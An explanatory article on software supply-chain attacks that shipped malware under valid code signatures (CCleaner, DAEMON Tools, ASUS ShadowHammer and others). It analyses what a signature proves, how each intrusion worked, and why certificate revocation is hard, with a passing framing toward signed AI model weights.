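# Malicious updates with valid signatures: CCleaner, ASUS, SolarWinds, 3CX and what they mean for signed model weights

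## What a software signature proves and how it is checked

Code signing attaches a digital signature to software so that whoever installs it can check which developer it came from and whether anyone has changed it on the way. Windows and macOS both look for these signatures when a user opens a downloaded program. In several well-documented attacks, though, intruders got into a software maker's systems and, without breaking any cryptography, caused the maker to send its customers malware under its own valid signature. The problem now also applies to model weights, the files of numbers that determine how a trained AI model behaves, because some AI developers have begun to sign them using much the same methods.

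### Digests, keys and certificates

A signature begins with a digest, a short value that a hash function computes from a file. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns a file of any size into 64 hexadecimal digits. Changing one byte of the file produces a completely different digest, and nobody knows how to build two files with the same digest. For up to three days in December 2025, malicious files circulated under the same name as the genuine installer for the text editor EmEditor. EmEditor's *[Important] Follow-up* lists the genuine file at 80,376,832 bytes, with a digest that starts e5f9c1e9. One of the malicious files was only 3,584 bytes longer, and its digest starts 4bea333d.

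To sign a digest, the developer needs a pair of matching keys. The developer keeps the private key (or signing key) secret and gives the public key to anyone who wants it. If H is the hash function and f is the file, the developer computes s = Sign(private key, H(f)) and ships s with f. The user's machine receives some file f′ and computes Verify(public key, H(f′), s). This succeeds only if someone made s with the matching private key and H(f′) = H(f), which in practice means that f′ and f are the same file.

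The arithmetic uses only those inputs. It doesn't take into account the history of f or who started the signing, so it works equally well on a carefully tested program and on a virus.

A public key is just a large number, so the user also needs a certificate showing whose it is. A certificate authority, a company such as Sectigo or DigiCert, checks the developer's identity and signs the certificate, which states that the key belongs to that developer. Operating systems come with the leading authorities' own certificates, and the user's machine follows a chain of certificates from the developer's up to one of these. The CA/Browser Forum, an association of certificate issuers and software companies, sets the rules. Its *Latest Code Signing Baseline Requirements* (2026) make clear that a certificate identifies the publisher and not "a particular software object". A company can therefore use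 one certificate for every release until the certificate expires. The maximum lifetime was 39 months, but the Forum's *Ballot CSC-31* (2025) cut it to 460 days for certificates issued from March 2026.

Programs often stay in use after their signing certificates expire, so the developer usually sends each signature to a timestamp authority, which adds the time and its own signature. A machine can then accept the developer's signature years later, provided the certificate was valid when the program was signed.

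If a signing key is compromised, the certificate authority revokes its certificate. The Forum's rules give it 24 hours to do so once it has evidence of the compromise, or reasonable assurance that the certificate was used to sign malicious code. But revoking a certificate can invalidate every file it ever signed, and most of those files may be fine. So the authority can choose a revocation date, even one in the past, and machines should keep accepting files with earlier timestamps. The date separates files only by when they were signed. If one malicious release sits in the middle of a year of good ones, the authority has to set the date before that release, and the maker has to sign the later good ones again.

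### One release, from source code to the user's machine

Suppose a small company makes a backup program. A programmer changes the source code, a colleague reviews and approves the change, and the company runs its tests. The approved source then goes to the build environment, the machines and tools that turn source code into the files the company ships. There, a compiler translates the source into machine code, the build adds libraries that other people wrote, and a packaging tool combines everything into an installer.

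The signing key is used only after that. *Security Considerations for Code Signing* (Cooper, Regenscheid and colleagues, 2018), a white paper from the US standards institute NIST and the National Security Agency, separates the developer, who submits a finished file, from the signer, who guards the key and checks that the developer is authorized to request a signature. It suggests that companies consider requiring two people to approve each request, and that they keep the key in a hardware module built for the purpose. Hardware of this kind became compulsory in June 2023 for certificates under the Forum's rules. The signer computes the installer's digest, signs it, obtains a timestamp and hands the file over for upload.

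The colleague reviewed source code, but the key was used to sign an installer. Between the review and the signing, software translated the source code into a form that hardly anyone reads and added material that the colleague may never have seen.

When the user opens the downloaded installer, Windows checks that the signature matches the file and that the certificate leads back to an authority it trusts. According to Microsoft's *SmartScreen reputation*, a filter called SmartScreen also checks whether the publisher is known and trusted, and whether other people have downloaded this exact file without trouble. A new file has no reputation of its own, but it can benefit from the reputation of the certificate used to sign it.

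The Mac equivalent is Gatekeeper. According to Apple's *Gatekeeper and runtime protection in macOS*, it checks that the program comes from an identified developer, that nobody has altered it, and that Apple has notarized it. It also asks the user's permission before opening the program for the first time. In notarization, which is separate from signing, Apple scans a copy of the program and issues a ticket if it finds no known malware. Apple can later withdraw its approval by issuing a revocation ticket, which stops the program from launching.

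Both systems catch things that a bare signature check would miss, but they are weak against new threats. A scan for known malware finds only what somebody has already identified, and a publisher's reputation is based on its past releases. An attacker who puts new malware in a new release from a long-trusted company therefore has close to the best chance of getting past both.

A signature also protects users only if software checks it. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-15556* (2026) reports that the updater in versions of the text editor Notepad++ before 8.8.9 did not cryptographically verify the installers it downloaded. An attacker who could redirect the traffic could therefore get any installer to run.

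### From "signed" to "reviewed"

What the user would like to conclude is that the file on the machine is the release that the developer's people reviewed. To get there from a valid signature takes four premises:

1. The file that arrived is exactly the file that was signed.
2. Only the developer's authorised release process used the signing key.
3. What that process signed came from the reviewed source, with nothing added.
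4. The parts and tools that the developer took from others were sound.

Therefore, the file is the reviewed release.

Cryptography supports premise 1 very well, though "exactly" is slightly too strong on Windows. Microsoft's *Understanding PE signatures* explains that the digest of a Windows program leaves out a few fields, including the area that holds the signature, because that area changes during signing. People can hide extra data there without invalidating the signature. The data cannot run by itself, but another program may read it and act on it, and attackers have exploited this since at least 2013. Windows has a stricter check, but an administrator has to switch it on.

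Platform makers claim no more than this for signatures. Microsoft's 2008 specification for its signing format says a signature asserts that the file comes from a particular publisher and that nobody has altered it since signing, but conveys nothing about "the intent or quality of the software" (overview reproduced in Vuorikoski, 2026, *Best practices for signature verifcation*). *Protecting Software Integrity Through Code Signing* (Cooper, Feldman and Witte, 2018), NIST's short summary of the white paper, concludes that signing gives assurance against tampering during distribution and maintenance, but does not list the build among the stages covered.

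Premises 2, 3 and 4 are facts about an organisation, and the evidence for them has to come from inside it. OpenAI had to gather such evidence after March 31, 2026, when an automated job in its signing process for Mac applications downloaded and ran a malicious version of Axios, a widely used code library. The job had access to the company's signing certificate. OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) concludes that the malware probably did not extract the certificate, based on when the malware ran, when the certificate entered the job, and the order of the job's steps. OpenAI also reviewed its past notarizations and found none that it did not expect. This is good evidence for premise 2, but a user who checks a signature cannot see any of it.

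OpenAI replaced the certificate anyway, but delayed full revocation until May 8 because it would have made macOS block new downloads and first launches of OpenAI's older applications. In May, attackers who had compromised two employees' devices reached source code repositories that contained signing certificates for several platforms. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) announced a second round of replacements. OpenAI found no malware signed in its name after either incident.

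Keeping the key in a hardware module makes it much harder to steal, but that alone doesn't make premise 2 true. An intruder who can submit a file to the signing system gets a valid signature without having the key. Cooper and colleagues therefore list key theft and the signing of malicious code through an intrusion as separate threats. The ShadowHammer attack, in which an old ASUS updater was altered and signed again, is a test of premise 2.

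Premise 3 concerns what happens between review and signing. Malware was compiled into CCleaner and DAEMON Tools before they were signed, and at SolarWinds, intruders replaced source code while it was being compiled. Premise 4 can fail even when the build is faithful, because good source code built with a bad library still yields a bad program. The most directly relevant case is 3CX, which shipped a signed installer containing an altered Microsoft file.

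A company that signs a file vouches for it, but only as far as the company knows. Cooper and colleagues write that signed code "reflects an organization's acceptance" of it, and they tell companies to vet code before signing, so there is some reason to read a signature as the company's word on all four premises. But a company that does not know about an intruder in its build environment will sign in good faith, and the user's machine will return the same result as it would for a clean release.

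### Similar attacks that work differently

Other kinds of attack also leave users with signed malware, and it is easy to lump them together with these.

Sometimes the attacker obtains a certificate under a false name. Microsoft's *Exposing Fox Tempest* (2026) describes a criminal service that did this. Its operators very likely used stolen American and Canadian identities to pass the identity check at Microsoft's own signing service. They obtained certificates that lasted 72 hours and charged customers between $5,000 and $9,000 to sign their malware. One group of customers used the service to sign a fake Microsoft Teams installer. Microsoft has revoked more than a thousand of the certificates. Here the identity check failed, and no software maker's release process was involved. A suspicious user could in principle have noticed that the publisher's name was wrong, but this is hard to do. *Issued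 for Abuse* (2018), a study of the underground trade in such certificates, notes that there is no official list of legitimate publishers to check a name against.

In other cases, a thief steals a real company's key and uses it to sign software unrelated to that company's products. ESET's *A few facts about Win32/Stuxnet CVE-2010-2568* (2010) reports that Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, installed drivers signed with certificates stolen from the hardware makers Realtek and JMicron, and that the certificate authority VeriSign revoked both certificates. Premise 2 is false in such a case, but no customer of either company received a tampered release through the usual channel.

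Finally, an attacker can leave the signed release alone and replace the download. In EmEditor's case, someone planted a script on the program's website that redirected the "Download Now" button to a different file. It redirected only visitors who were not logged in, so that the site's administrators would not notice. The genuine installer was signed by EmEditor's maker, Emurasoft, Inc. The substitutes were signed by "WALSHAM INVESTMENTS LIMITED", using certificates from Microsoft that were valid for three days. Fox Tempest sold similar short-lived certificates, but neither Microsoft's account nor EmEditor's connects the two. According to EmEditor, people who updated from within the program were not affected.

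Emurasoft now prints the installer's SHA-256 digest on its download page and encourages users to check the signature. Either check would have exposed the December files, which had the wrong name on the certificate and the wrong digest. But malware added before signing would pass both checks, because the certificate would name the right company and the company would publish the tampered file's digest.

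## CCleaner and DAEMON Tools: malware compiled into a program before signing

On August 15, 2017, Piriform released version 5.33 of CCleaner, a Windows utility for deleting temporary files and managing installed software. Piriform claimed more than two billion downloads of CCleaner. Users got the new version from Piriform's own servers, signed with the company's valid certificate. The 32-bit program inside the installer already contained a backdoor when it was signed. A backdoor is hidden code through which an outsider can send further malware to a machine.

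### From a developer's workstation to the build server

Avast, an antivirus company, had bought Piriform on July 18, four weeks before the infected release. It therefore owned the machines the intruders had used, and most of what anyone knows about the break-in comes from its reports. The break-in began almost four months earlier than Avast first estimated. Avast's *Update to the CCleaner 5.33.6162 Security Incident* (2017) suggested July 3, because a certificate on the attackers' server had that date.

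Avast's *Recent findings from CCleaner APT investigation reveal that attackers entered the Piriform* (2018) gives the later account. At 5 a.m. on March 11, someone connected to a Piriform developer's unattended workstation through TeamViewer, a remote-control program. The login worked the first time, so the intruder already had the credentials. Avast could only guess that the developer had reused them for another service, which had leaked them.

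Two attempts to install malware failed because the intruders lacked administrator rights, but a third, using a script, worked. At 4 a.m. the next day they moved to a second unattended computer through Windows' Remote Desktop. Two days after that, they infected the first computer with the same malware.

Avast saw little activity from the intruders for the next several weeks, probably because they were preparing their next tool, a custom version of ShadowPad with a compilation date of April 4. ShadowPad is a platform for controlling other people's computers. On April 12 the intruders disguised it as a component of Microsoft's .NET software and installed it on four Piriform computers, including a build server. A keylogger recorded what people typed on these computers, including in Visual Studio, Microsoft's tool for writing and compiling Windows programs. The intruders used passwords from the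 keylogger to get into other machines on the network.

Avast's *New investigations into the CCleaner incident point to a possible third stage* (2018) dates the malware's arrival on the build server to between March 11 and July 4. The first CCleaner build with the backdoor appeared on August 2, nearly five months after the TeamViewer login. CrowdStrike's *Protecting the Software Supply Chain* (2017) gives the compilation times recorded in the files: August 1 for the malware and August 3 for the two infected programs it examined. Such times are easy to fake, and these don't quite match Avast's date, but they suggest that the intruders finished the malware only a day or two before adding it to CCleaner. Piriform then had the infected build for nearly two weeks before releasing it.

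### Code that runs before the program does

When a Windows program starts, it usually first runs a standard block of startup code added by the compiler. This code, part of the runtime, prepares memory and then starts the main program. Piriform's *Security Notification for CCleaner v5.33.6162* (2017) explains that the backdoor was in this block. An extra call in the startup code decrypted about 10 kilobytes of hidden data, unpacked a small library from it and ran the library in the background while CCleaner opened as usual.

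The library waited ten minutes, probably to outlast automated analysis systems that watch a new program only briefly. It quit if the user was not an administrator. Otherwise it collected the computer's name, its installed software, its running programs and some network details, and sent them to the attackers' server. It labelled this traffic with the address of a genuine Piriform website. The server could reply with more code, which analysts called the second stage.

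Where the malware was hidden suggests how it got in. In *Morphisec Discovers CCleaner Backdoor Saving Millions of Avast Users*, Michael Gorelik (2017) of the security company Morphisec wrote that someone had probably altered one of Visual Studio's runtime files on the machine that compiled CCleaner. If he is right, Piriform's own source code could have been clean. A reviewer could have read every line of it and found nothing, because the compiler would have taken the malicious code from a file that nobody at Piriform had written or had any reason to read.

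Gorelik also writes that the build machine signed the program automatically, so the intruders did not need to steal the key or ask anyone for a signature. Requiring two people to approve each signing, as the NIST white paper suggests, might not have helped, because version 5.33 was a real release from the usual machine and the approvers would have been expecting it.

Premise 3 failed here, because what the release process signed was not built only from the reviewed source. Premise 2 held, at least in a narrow sense, since Piriform's normal process used Piriform's key. Premise 4 seems to have held too. The runtime file originally came from Microsoft, but there is no sign that anything was wrong with it when it reached Piriform.

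Gorelik's explanation is still only probable. Piriform's notice describes an unauthorised modification of the program file, which would also fit an intruder who patched the finished program just before signing. Avast wrote only that the change happened during the build process. On either account, the malware entered after the point at which a reviewer would have read the code. (The SolarWinds intruders took a third route and replaced source code during compilation.)

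### Four weeks until discovery

Morphisec's product blocked CCleaner installations at customers' sites on August 20 and 21 because the program was suspiciously injecting code into memory. Morphisec did not investigate until September 11, when some of those customers shared their logs, and it alerted Avast the next morning.

Cisco Talos (2017), the network equipment maker's threat research group, found the problem independently on September 13, when a new detection tool it was testing with customers flagged the CCleaner installer. When Talos published its findings on September 18, only one of 64 antivirus scanners flagged the file.

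By then Piriform had already replaced version 5.33 with version 5.34, which it released on September 12, the day of Morphisec's warning. Piriform described 5.34 as a regularly scheduled update, according to Help Net Security's *Hackers backdoored CCleaner, likely affecting millions of users*, so the release was not a response to the warning. Avast checked that 5.34 was clean, but its reports don't explain why the backdoor in 5.33 was missing from the new build.

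Avast and law enforcement had the attackers' server shut down on September 15. In case the server disappeared, the malware had a formula that generated a new fallback web address each month, but the attackers had not registered these addresses and Talos registered them first.

Piriform also repaired the infected version, changing its number from 5.33.6162 to 5.33.6163, and sent it as an automatic update to customers whose software could receive one. *YARA rules for CCleaner 5.33* (2017), by the security company NVISO, describes finding this repaired copy while searching a public collection of suspicious files for infected ones. The file was clean and had a valid Piriform signature from September 14, but NVISO wrote that it was uncertain where the file came from and what it was for. The signature showed that Piriform had signed the file, but not whether it was a repair, a test or something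 the attackers had made.

Piriform had signed the infected 5.33, the repaired copy and the clean 5.34 with the same certificate, so any revocation date that invalidated the infected version's signature would also have invalidated the other two. Piriform got a new certificate on September 20 and used it to sign version 5.35, and Avast (2017) announced that it had revoked the old one.

Talos had warned that a new certificate would be of little use if the attackers still had access that let them compromise it. Avast moved Piriform's build environment onto its own infrastructure and replaced all the hardware.

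### 2.27 million installations and 40 targets

Avast put the number of affected users at 2.27 million, but the backdoor did not necessarily run on all of their machines. NVISO points out that on 64-bit Windows, the installer added both a 32-bit and a 64-bit program, and the shortcuts opened the 64-bit one, which was clean. CCleaner Cloud, a smaller product for businesses, also had an infected version.

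Avast estimated that the number of machines that received the second stage was probably at least in the hundreds. It had first said that the second stage never ran, based on data from the roughly 30% of CCleaner users who also had Avast's security software. Avast withdrew that statement after investigators obtained files from the attackers' server. Cisco Talos found a database table there that listed 20 machines as having received the second stage, but the records covered only about four days.

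That was also wrong, but in the other direction. The records were short because the attackers' database had crashed on September 10, apparently when the server ran out of disk space. But the attackers had copied the old data to a second server before rebuilding the database, and Avast got access to that server with help from US law enforcement. Avast's *Additional information regarding the recent CCleaner APT security incident* (2017) gives the totals from the combined records, which go back to August 18: 1,646,536 computers contacted the server, and 40 received the second stage. Avast repeated the figure of 40 in both of its 2018 reports. Records are missing for about 40 hours between the crash and the rebuild, so a few more machines may have received the second stage.

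Forty machines is about one in every 57,000 installations. Talos found the script that selected them. The script compared each machine's network domain, address and name with lists that the attackers could edit, and sent the second stage only when something matched. The listed domains belonged to large technology companies, including Cisco, which owns Talos. The two organisations with the most affected machines were missing from the list when the server went down, and Avast suspects that the attackers removed them after getting what they wanted. Someone testing CCleaner outside the targeted organisations would probably never have received the second stage.

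The second stage was unsigned and hid in altered copies of files from Corel and Symantec products. The attackers no longer needed Piriform's signature by then, because code already running on the machine could download and start whatever the server sent.

### Intruder or employee?

In the first days, analysts outside Avast and Piriform had little evidence besides the signed files. Because the signature was valid, they could rule out a simple swap or alteration on the download server. The program also contained the path to a debugging file, which Visual Studio records by default, and this appeared to be a folder for version 5.33 on a Piriform build machine. The path shows that the attackers started from Piriform's own build rather than writing an imitation, but it does not show when they added the malware, because patching the finished program would have left the path unchanged.

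Two versions of the program were infected. CrowdStrike reported that they were compiled about 12 minutes apart, and Talos found two samples signed about 15 minutes apart. This looks more like a routine build producing several variants in a row than someone altering a single file by hand, though it isn't proof.

Talos concluded from the signature and the debugging location that an external attacker had probably compromised part of the development or build environment. It added that an insider could have inserted the code deliberately, or that someone could have taken over an insider's account. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation, an open-source software organisation, keeps a catalogue of supply-chain attacks. Its entry, *Foxif/CCleaner*, leaves open whether the compromise occurred in the source code repository, the packaging or the publishing. Piriform declined in its first notice to speculate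 about who was responsible or how they had done it.

Talos could not have done much better with the evidence it had. An intruder and a disgruntled employee could each make the same change to the runtime file on the build machine. The machine would then compile the same program and sign it with the same key, so nothing a user can check would differ between the two cases. A better hash function or a longer key would not change this.

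Evidence from inside Piriform settled the question, and Avast could collect it because it owned the company. Avast had records of the TeamViewer login at 5 a.m. and the move to a second computer a day later. On Piriform's computers it found ShadowPad, the keylogger's records and early versions of both stages of the malware. It also found versions of ShadowPad used against targets in South Korea and Russia.

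The attack was much more likely an outside intrusion than the work of an employee. The intruders twice failed to install malware because they lacked administrator rights, and they stole passwords with a keylogger. An employee with access to the build server would probably not have needed to do this. Avast never found out how the intruders got the first password, so an employee could in theory have given it to them. Avast published the details of the login in April 2018, seven months after the public learned of the attack.

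The intruders' identity is less certain. Talos confirmed that some of the code overlapped with malware from Group 72, an espionage group also called Axiom, but did not treat this as proof. Avast named Axiom as the likely culprit in 2018, though it had earlier pointed out that such clues are easy to forge. It had also plotted the times at which the operator logged in to the server. The pattern looked like a normal working week in a time zone four or five hours ahead of UTC, which fits Russia or India better than China. Several people working in different places could also have produced it.

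### DAEMON Tools, April to May 2026

Almost nine years later, attackers also hid a backdoor in the startup code of DAEMON Tools, another popular Windows program. It opens disk images, files that hold the contents of a whole disc, as if they were physical drives. The security company Kaspersky (2026) found that installers on the program's official website had been infected since April 8. Three of the installed programs contained the backdoor, and all three had valid signatures from the developer, AVB Disc Soft.

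The three programs launched whenever the computer started, and each contacted a server whose web address differed from the real DAEMON Tools address by little more than a missing hyphen. The server could reply with a command for the computer to run. Someone had registered the false address on March 27, twelve days before the first infected installer.

Kaspersky's software recorded several thousand attempts to infect machines in more than 100 countries. About 10% of the affected systems belonged to businesses and other organisations. In most cases the attackers tried to install only a program that collected information about the machine, much as the first stage of the CCleaner malware did. They sent a further backdoor to about a dozen machines at government, scientific, manufacturing and retail organisations in Russia, Belarus and Thailand. Some of the commands for installing it contained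 spelling mistakes that stopped it from starting, which suggests a person was typing them. Kaspersky found a third, more elaborate tool at only one organisation, an educational institution in Russia.

These counts are less complete than those for CCleaner because Avast had the attackers' own database, whereas Kaspersky could see only machines that ran its products. Help Net Security's *Attackers compromised Daemon Tools software to deliver backdoors* (2026) notes that the United States bans Kaspersky's software and that several other Western countries restrict its use in government. The figures could easily omit American victims, for example.

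The attack went unnoticed for about a month, nearly as long as the one at Piriform. Disc Soft's *Security Incident Affecting DAEMON Tools Lite* says that the company received a warning on the morning of May 5 and released a clean version, 12.6, within 12 hours. The company confirmed "unauthorized interference within our infrastructure" and said that some installation packages "were impacted within our build environment". According to Disc Soft, the attack affected the free edition of DAEMON Tools Lite and none of its other products or editions.

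### How the DAEMON Tools files were altered is still unknown

Disc Soft's statement places the tampering in the build environment but does not describe how it was done. The company was still looking for the root cause when Infosecurity Magazine's *Daemon Tools Developer Confirms Software Was Trojanized* reported the statement, which the article dates to May 7. The official vulnerability record, which GCVE (2026) reproduces, is less specific and places the intrusion in the company's "build or distribution infrastructure".

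Access to the distribution systems alone would not have been enough, because changing a signed program invalidates its signature. The attackers must have changed the programs before Disc Soft signed them, or changed them afterwards and obtained new signatures. In the first case, they may have altered a runtime file on the build machine, as Gorelik suspected at Piriform, changed the source code, or patched the compiled programs before signing. Any of these would mean that premise 3 failed. In the second case, premise 2 failed, because someone other than the authorised release process had use of the key.

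Disc Soft's wording and the number of infected builds both suggest a change before signing. Kaspersky lists eight infected installers with different build numbers, from 12.5.0.2421 to 12.5.0.2434. An intruder could have tampered with each one separately, but a single lasting change to something every build used would have had the same result with much less work. The malware's location in the startup code fits an altered runtime file, though it is also a natural place to patch a finished program.

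It is less clear why the paid editions were not infected. The attackers may have changed a part of the build that only the free edition used, or they may have chosen to target the edition with the most users.

Kaspersky found Chinese text in the information collector but did not attribute the attack to a group. In September, Microsoft's *NeedyMantis* (2026) described a set of tools for keeping long-term access to a compromised network. According to IntelFusions' *China-linked hackers hide backdoor inside trusted apps* (2026), Microsoft discovered the tools by following traces from the DAEMON Tools attack, and it tracks the group behind that attack as Storm-3069. Microsoft links the activity to operators in China but has not attributed it to the Chinese state.

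This makes a lone employee at Disc Soft an unlikely culprit, which the signed programs could not have shown. But it doesn't explain how the group got in or which file it changed, so people outside the company cannot tell whether a cleaner build machine would have stopped the attack, or whether Disc Soft also needed tighter control over its signing key.

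## ShadowHammer: an old ASUS updater altered and signed again

Between June and November 2018, ASUS's update servers sent customers malware with a valid ASUS signature. It arrived through Live Update, a program that comes with most ASUS computers and fetches new drivers, firmware and applications. Kaspersky's *Operation ShadowHammer* (2019) made the attack public the following March.

The ASUS attackers took an updater that ASUS had compiled in March 2015, altered the finished program and signed it again with ASUS's key. This violates premise 2, that only the developer's authorised release process used the key. At Piriform, by contrast, the company's normal release process signed the infected build of CCleaner.

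### Patching a finished program

Kaspersky found the original 2015 updater, which was clean and properly signed, and could see exactly what they had overwritten.

In the earlier infected files, the attackers replaced the program's main function with their own, which loaded a hidden program from the part of the file that normally holds icons and other resources. They overwrote the existing contents, so the file stayed the same size. By September 2018 they had switched to changing a runtime function that normally runs when a program closes, and hiding a short decryption routine in unused space at the end of the code. Kaspersky believes they did this to avoid detection.

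The attackers used the same 2015 file every time, with a tool that could insert malware on demand. Kaspersky collected 230 samples with different code and lists of targets. The attackers had to sign each sample separately, so they must have been able to use the key repeatedly over several months.

On February 1, 2019, ASUS gave Kaspersky an archive of its Live Update releases from 2018 onwards. None was infected, and all had been signed with different certificates from the malicious files. As far as anyone outside ASUS can tell, its source code and builds had not been tampered with. Code review, a clean build machine and release testing would not have stopped the attack, because the malicious files never went through them. ASUS would have had a better chance of noticing the attack if it had regularly compared the files on its update servers with a list of the digests of its real releases.

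The same group apparently also knew how to infect a build. Kaspersky found related malware in signed video games from Asian companies, where it seemed to have been compiled into recent versions. It also found a tampered copy of Microsoft's linker, the tool that joins compiled code and libraries into a finished program. When the linker tried to open a standard runtime library, the malware substituted a malicious one, but only if the program being linked had a particular name. The tampered linker shows that attackers do use the kind of method Gorelik suspected at Piriform, where he thought someone had altered a runtime file. Kaspersky could not determine whether the intruders had installed the linker or a developer had unknowingly downloaded it.

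### 600 addresses and at least 57,000 computers

The malware looked up the computer's MAC addresses, the identifiers that manufacturers assign to network adapters. It computed a digest of each address and compared the results with a list stored in the program. If it found a match, it downloaded more malware from a server at asushotfix.com, which had no connection to ASUS. Otherwise it did almost nothing. Because the list was inside the signed file, the attackers had to make and sign a new file to change it, whereas the CCleaner attackers could edit their list on a server.

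This also gave researchers the lists. Kaspersky extracted 14 of them, with between 8 and 307 entries each, and recovered all of the more than 600 addresses behind the digests. A MAC address has 48 bits, and the first 24 usually identify the manufacturer. That leaves about 17 million possible addresses for each manufacturer's prefix, and a computer can quickly try them all to find those that match the digests.

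The 600 addresses on the lists may represent fewer than 600 computers. A laptop often has both a wired and a wireless adapter, and some of the lists required two addresses to match. One listed address belongs to a virtual adapter and is the same for everyone with a certain version of VMware's software, so the attackers paired it with the address of a real network card. There may also be more targets on lists that Kaspersky never found.

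Nobody knows how many computers received the altered updater. Kaspersky counted more than 57,000 of its own users who had installed it. It could not calculate a worldwide total, but estimated that the attack had possibly affected more than a million people. Its researchers also gave lower estimates at the time, of about half a million machines or "hundreds of thousands". Kaspersky extrapolated these estimates from its own customers and did not publish a calculation. The American security company Symantec independently found at least 13,000 infected computers among its customers. About 15% of those were in the United States, compared with about 5% of Kaspersky's, which shows how much the figures depend on each company's customer base.

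Even less is known about what happened to the intended victims. The attackers' server went offline in November 2018, two months before Kaspersky discovered the attack, so researchers never obtained the second stage. Kaspersky believes at least one customer, in Russia, received it on October 29.

In June 2018, a Reddit user posted a screenshot of a "critical" ASUS update that had no name or version number. In September, another user described a similar update with a release date of March 2015. People in the June discussion checked the signature and ran the file through antivirus scanners, and many decided that it was safe. But Kaspersky later found that the file someone had uploaded for scanning was not one of the malicious updates. It was probably the genuine Live Update program, so the clean result did not show that the update was safe.

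### Did the attackers copy the key or use it inside ASUS?

The attackers used two ASUS certificates. The first was valid from July 27, 2015 to August 1, 2018, and they apparently switched to the second because the first had expired. None of the altered updaters had a timestamp, so signatures made with the first certificate would have become invalid after August 1. Kaspersky suggests that the attackers left out the timestamps to hide when they were working.

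Both were ordinary code-signing certificates. ASUS signed its genuine Live Update releases with an extended validation certificate, which requires a more thorough check of the company and a key kept in special hardware. Kaspersky concluded that the attackers had no access to that hardware. According to Thales, which makes such hardware, developers could still generate the keys for ordinary certificates in software at the time, which made the keys much easier to copy.

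The attackers may have copied ASUS's private keys and signed the files on their own computers, or they may have signed them on a machine on ASUS's network that had the keys installed. Kaspersky considered these the most likely explanations but did not choose between them. Vitaly Kamluk, who led its research, said that the use of an old program with a current certificate suggested the attackers had access to ASUS's signing server but not to the server that compiled new releases. This is plausible, but a copied key would explain the same facts, because someone with the key and an old updater would only have needed a way to put files on ASUS's update servers.

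The other clues are no more decisive. The change of certificate suggests that the attackers had access to ASUS's network for some time, unless they found both keys together. The missing timestamps might indicate a copied key if ASUS's own signing system always added them, but Kaspersky did not report whether it did. The signatures themselves look the same whether the attackers copied the key or used ASUS's signing system. *Understanding the Status and Strategies of the Code Signing Abuse Ecosystem* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts key theft and access to a publisher's signing machine in the same category.

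For ASUS, though, it mattered whether the attackers had only used a machine inside the network or had copied a key. If they had only used the machine, removing them from the network would have ended the problem, and the machine's records might have shown what they signed. If they had copied a key, they could have kept signing files, without leaving any record at ASUS, until the certificate expired or was revoked.

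The two cases also call for different protection. A hardware module guards against copying of the key, but not against an intruder who can submit files for signing. A second approver could stop such an intruder, but only by checking that each file belongs to a planned release. A 2015 updater submitted for signing in 2018 should have looked strange. A company can also compare its signing records with its releases afterwards, but that won't reveal files signed with a copied key. OpenAI had a better record to check after the Axios incident, because an intruder could not have altered Apple's list of notarized applications.

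How the attackers first got into ASUS is also unknown. ASUS was one of the main targets of the CCleaner attack, and Costin Raiu, another Kaspersky researcher, said that attack might have given them access. Kaspersky linked ShadowHammer to Barium, Microsoft's name for the group behind ShadowPad, but said that precise attribution was not possible.

### ASUS's response

Kaspersky found the attack on January 29, 2019 and met ASUS in person two days later. ASUS provided its latest updater that day and the archive of earlier versions the next. In March, Kamluk said that ASUS had been largely unresponsive since then and had not warned its customers. He also said that in January the company had denied that the malware came from its server. Kaspersky's April report, however, thanked ASUS for its quick response just before the Lunar New Year holiday.

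On March 26, the day after the news became public, ASUS (2019) acknowledged an attack on its Live Update servers. It said the attack had affected "a small number of devices" and that customer service staff were contacting users. It had released a fixed version of Live Update, 3.6.8, with additional verification and stronger encryption, and offered a tool for checking whether a computer was affected. The statement did not mention certificates or signing keys. CRN's *Asus Response To 'ShadowHammer' Hack* criticized ASUS for not explaining why the attack succeeded.

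Meanwhile, ASUS kept using one of the compromised certificates. Kaspersky found new ASUS software signed with it a month after first warning the company, and alerted ASUS again. By late March ASUS had stopped, according to Kamluk, but neither certificate had been revoked. Kaspersky was still calling for ASUS's two certificates to be revoked in April. One had already expired, but anyone with a copy of the other certificate's private key could still have signed malware as ASUS.

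The CA/Browser Forum (2023) later made its revocation rules stricter. But the 24-hour deadline for revocation helps only once the certificate authority knows of the problem. *Code Signing*, a summary of earlier research on revocation, reported an average delay of 171 days between discovery and revocation.

The attack received a vulnerability number only on December 17, 2025, almost seven years after its discovery. MITRE's *CVE-2025-59374* (2025), a record submitted by ASUS, rates the problem 9.3 out of 10 and classifies it as embedded malicious code. The American cybersecurity agency CISA added the vulnerability to its list of exploited vulnerabilities the same day. SecurityWeek's *CISA Warns of Exploited Flaw in Asus Update Tool* explains that the warning refers to ShadowHammer rather than a new attack. ASUS had ended support for Live Update in October 2021, and its record says that no currently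 supported product is affected.

The record lists versions of Live Update before 3.6.6 as affected. This fits the names of the malicious downloads, which included VER360, VER362 and VER365. But the releases in ASUS's archive were clean, so an old version number does not prove that a copy is infected. The record describes the modifications only as unauthorised and does not mention that the malicious files had valid signatures.

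### Why revocation also affects good releases

ASUS had a reason to hesitate over revoking the two certificates. It had used them to sign at least 3,000 legitimate files, including its GPU Tweak and PC Link programs, and Kaspersky acknowledged that this made revocation very hard.

If the certificate authority had revoked the second certificate with a date just before the first malicious signature, everything ASUS signed with it after that date would have become invalid, including the software it released after Kaspersky's warning. Each legitimate file ASUS continued to sign with the certificate added to the number that revocation would invalidate.

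The missing timestamps should have helped, because a file without one can't be shown to predate the revocation date and should fail the check whatever date the authority chooses. Revoking the second certificate as of the current day would have invalidated the known malicious files that still had valid signatures, while genuine files with timestamps would have stayed valid. But Kaspersky didn't know everything the attackers had signed, and if the attackers had added timestamps to other files, those would have stayed valid too.

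In a study of 3.2 million signed malicious Windows files, Zhao and colleagues found that revocation often goes wrong. Trusted authorities had issued 11,797 of the certificates used to sign malware, but had revoked only 17.56% of them. The researchers also examined 1,354 revoked certificates for which they had timestamped malicious files. In 322 cases, the authority had set the revocation date after the first malicious signature, which left the signatures on 2,792 malicious files valid.

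Authorities can avoid this mistake by setting the date at or before the day the certificate became valid, as they had done for 941 of the 1,354. That invalidates every file ever signed with the certificate, which does no harm if a criminal obtained it under a false name and signed only malware. But Zhao and colleagues found that 77.78% of stolen certificates were still used to sign harmless software after the theft, usually because the owner had not noticed. Invalidating every file signed with one of those certificates also breaks the owner's own products.

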